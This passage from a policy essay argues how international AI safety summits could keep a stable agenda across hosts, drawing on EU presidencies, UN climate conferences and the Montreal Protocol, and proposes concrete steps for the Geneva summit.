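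The memo's shared plan is modelled on the EU's trio of presidencies, which has a joint 18-month programme within which each government keeps its own priorities. An EU chair is also restrained by the right of any member to put an item on the agenda, and a similar right would make more difference to the summits than a shared plan. If any five governments could require an hour on risk thresholds, an uninterested host could give the subject a bad slot but could not leave it out.

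Hosts of the yearly UN climate conferences are chosen through a combination of bids and rotation between regions, and they have very different interests, including in fossil fuels. A host can influence the mood, the side events and the emphasis, but it cannot turn the conference into one about trade, because a treaty defines the subject and the treaty's secretariat organises the meetings. Velasco and colleagues similarly attributed part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, to its clear scope.

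That stability requires slow negotiation among nearly 200 governments, any of which can hold up an agreement. The AI summits were attractive because they avoided this. Governments could define the summits' subject without a treaty by agreeing on a single page stating that each summit will receive the International AI Safety Report, hear from the safety institutes and review earlier promises on severe risks, whatever else the host adds. Velasco and colleagues thought a mandate would be stronger if participants agreed to it explicitly, and the summits have never had such a mandate.

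### What Geneva could still adopt

Swiss officials said in December 2025 that it was too early to fix the programme because topics in AI go out of date within months. They had already received more than 80 suggestions from government offices and outside groups, and planned to start work with partners in September 2026. The cross-party motions give them a ready subject for one of the working groups. France and India each made safety one group among several, so a group alone does not guarantee a subject sustained attention. It would help if the group had its own line in the declaration and a date to report back in the UAE, and if Switzerland and the UAE chaired it jointly.

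Before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues argued that locking in existing commitments might matter more than making stronger ones, since asking for too much too soon could drive governments away. That advice suits a host with CHF 6 million and little influence over Washington. Switzerland could ask the 20 companies that have signed the Seoul commitments (16 at the summit and four later) to report on their frameworks, and ask ministers whether they still intend to work on thresholds. Neither request would create new regulation, so Rösti should find both acceptable.

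A permanent team would be harder, because it would need money after June 2027 and the Emirati government's consent. Geneva does have the conference facilities, the diplomatic missions and the International Telecommunication Union, whose AI for Good summit will take place back-to-back with this summit. Velasco and colleagues imagined a unit that could start small and grow. The draft Swiss budget for 2027 includes CHF 155,000 for an evening reception for ordinary visitors. That amount would probably pay one person to keep the list for a year.
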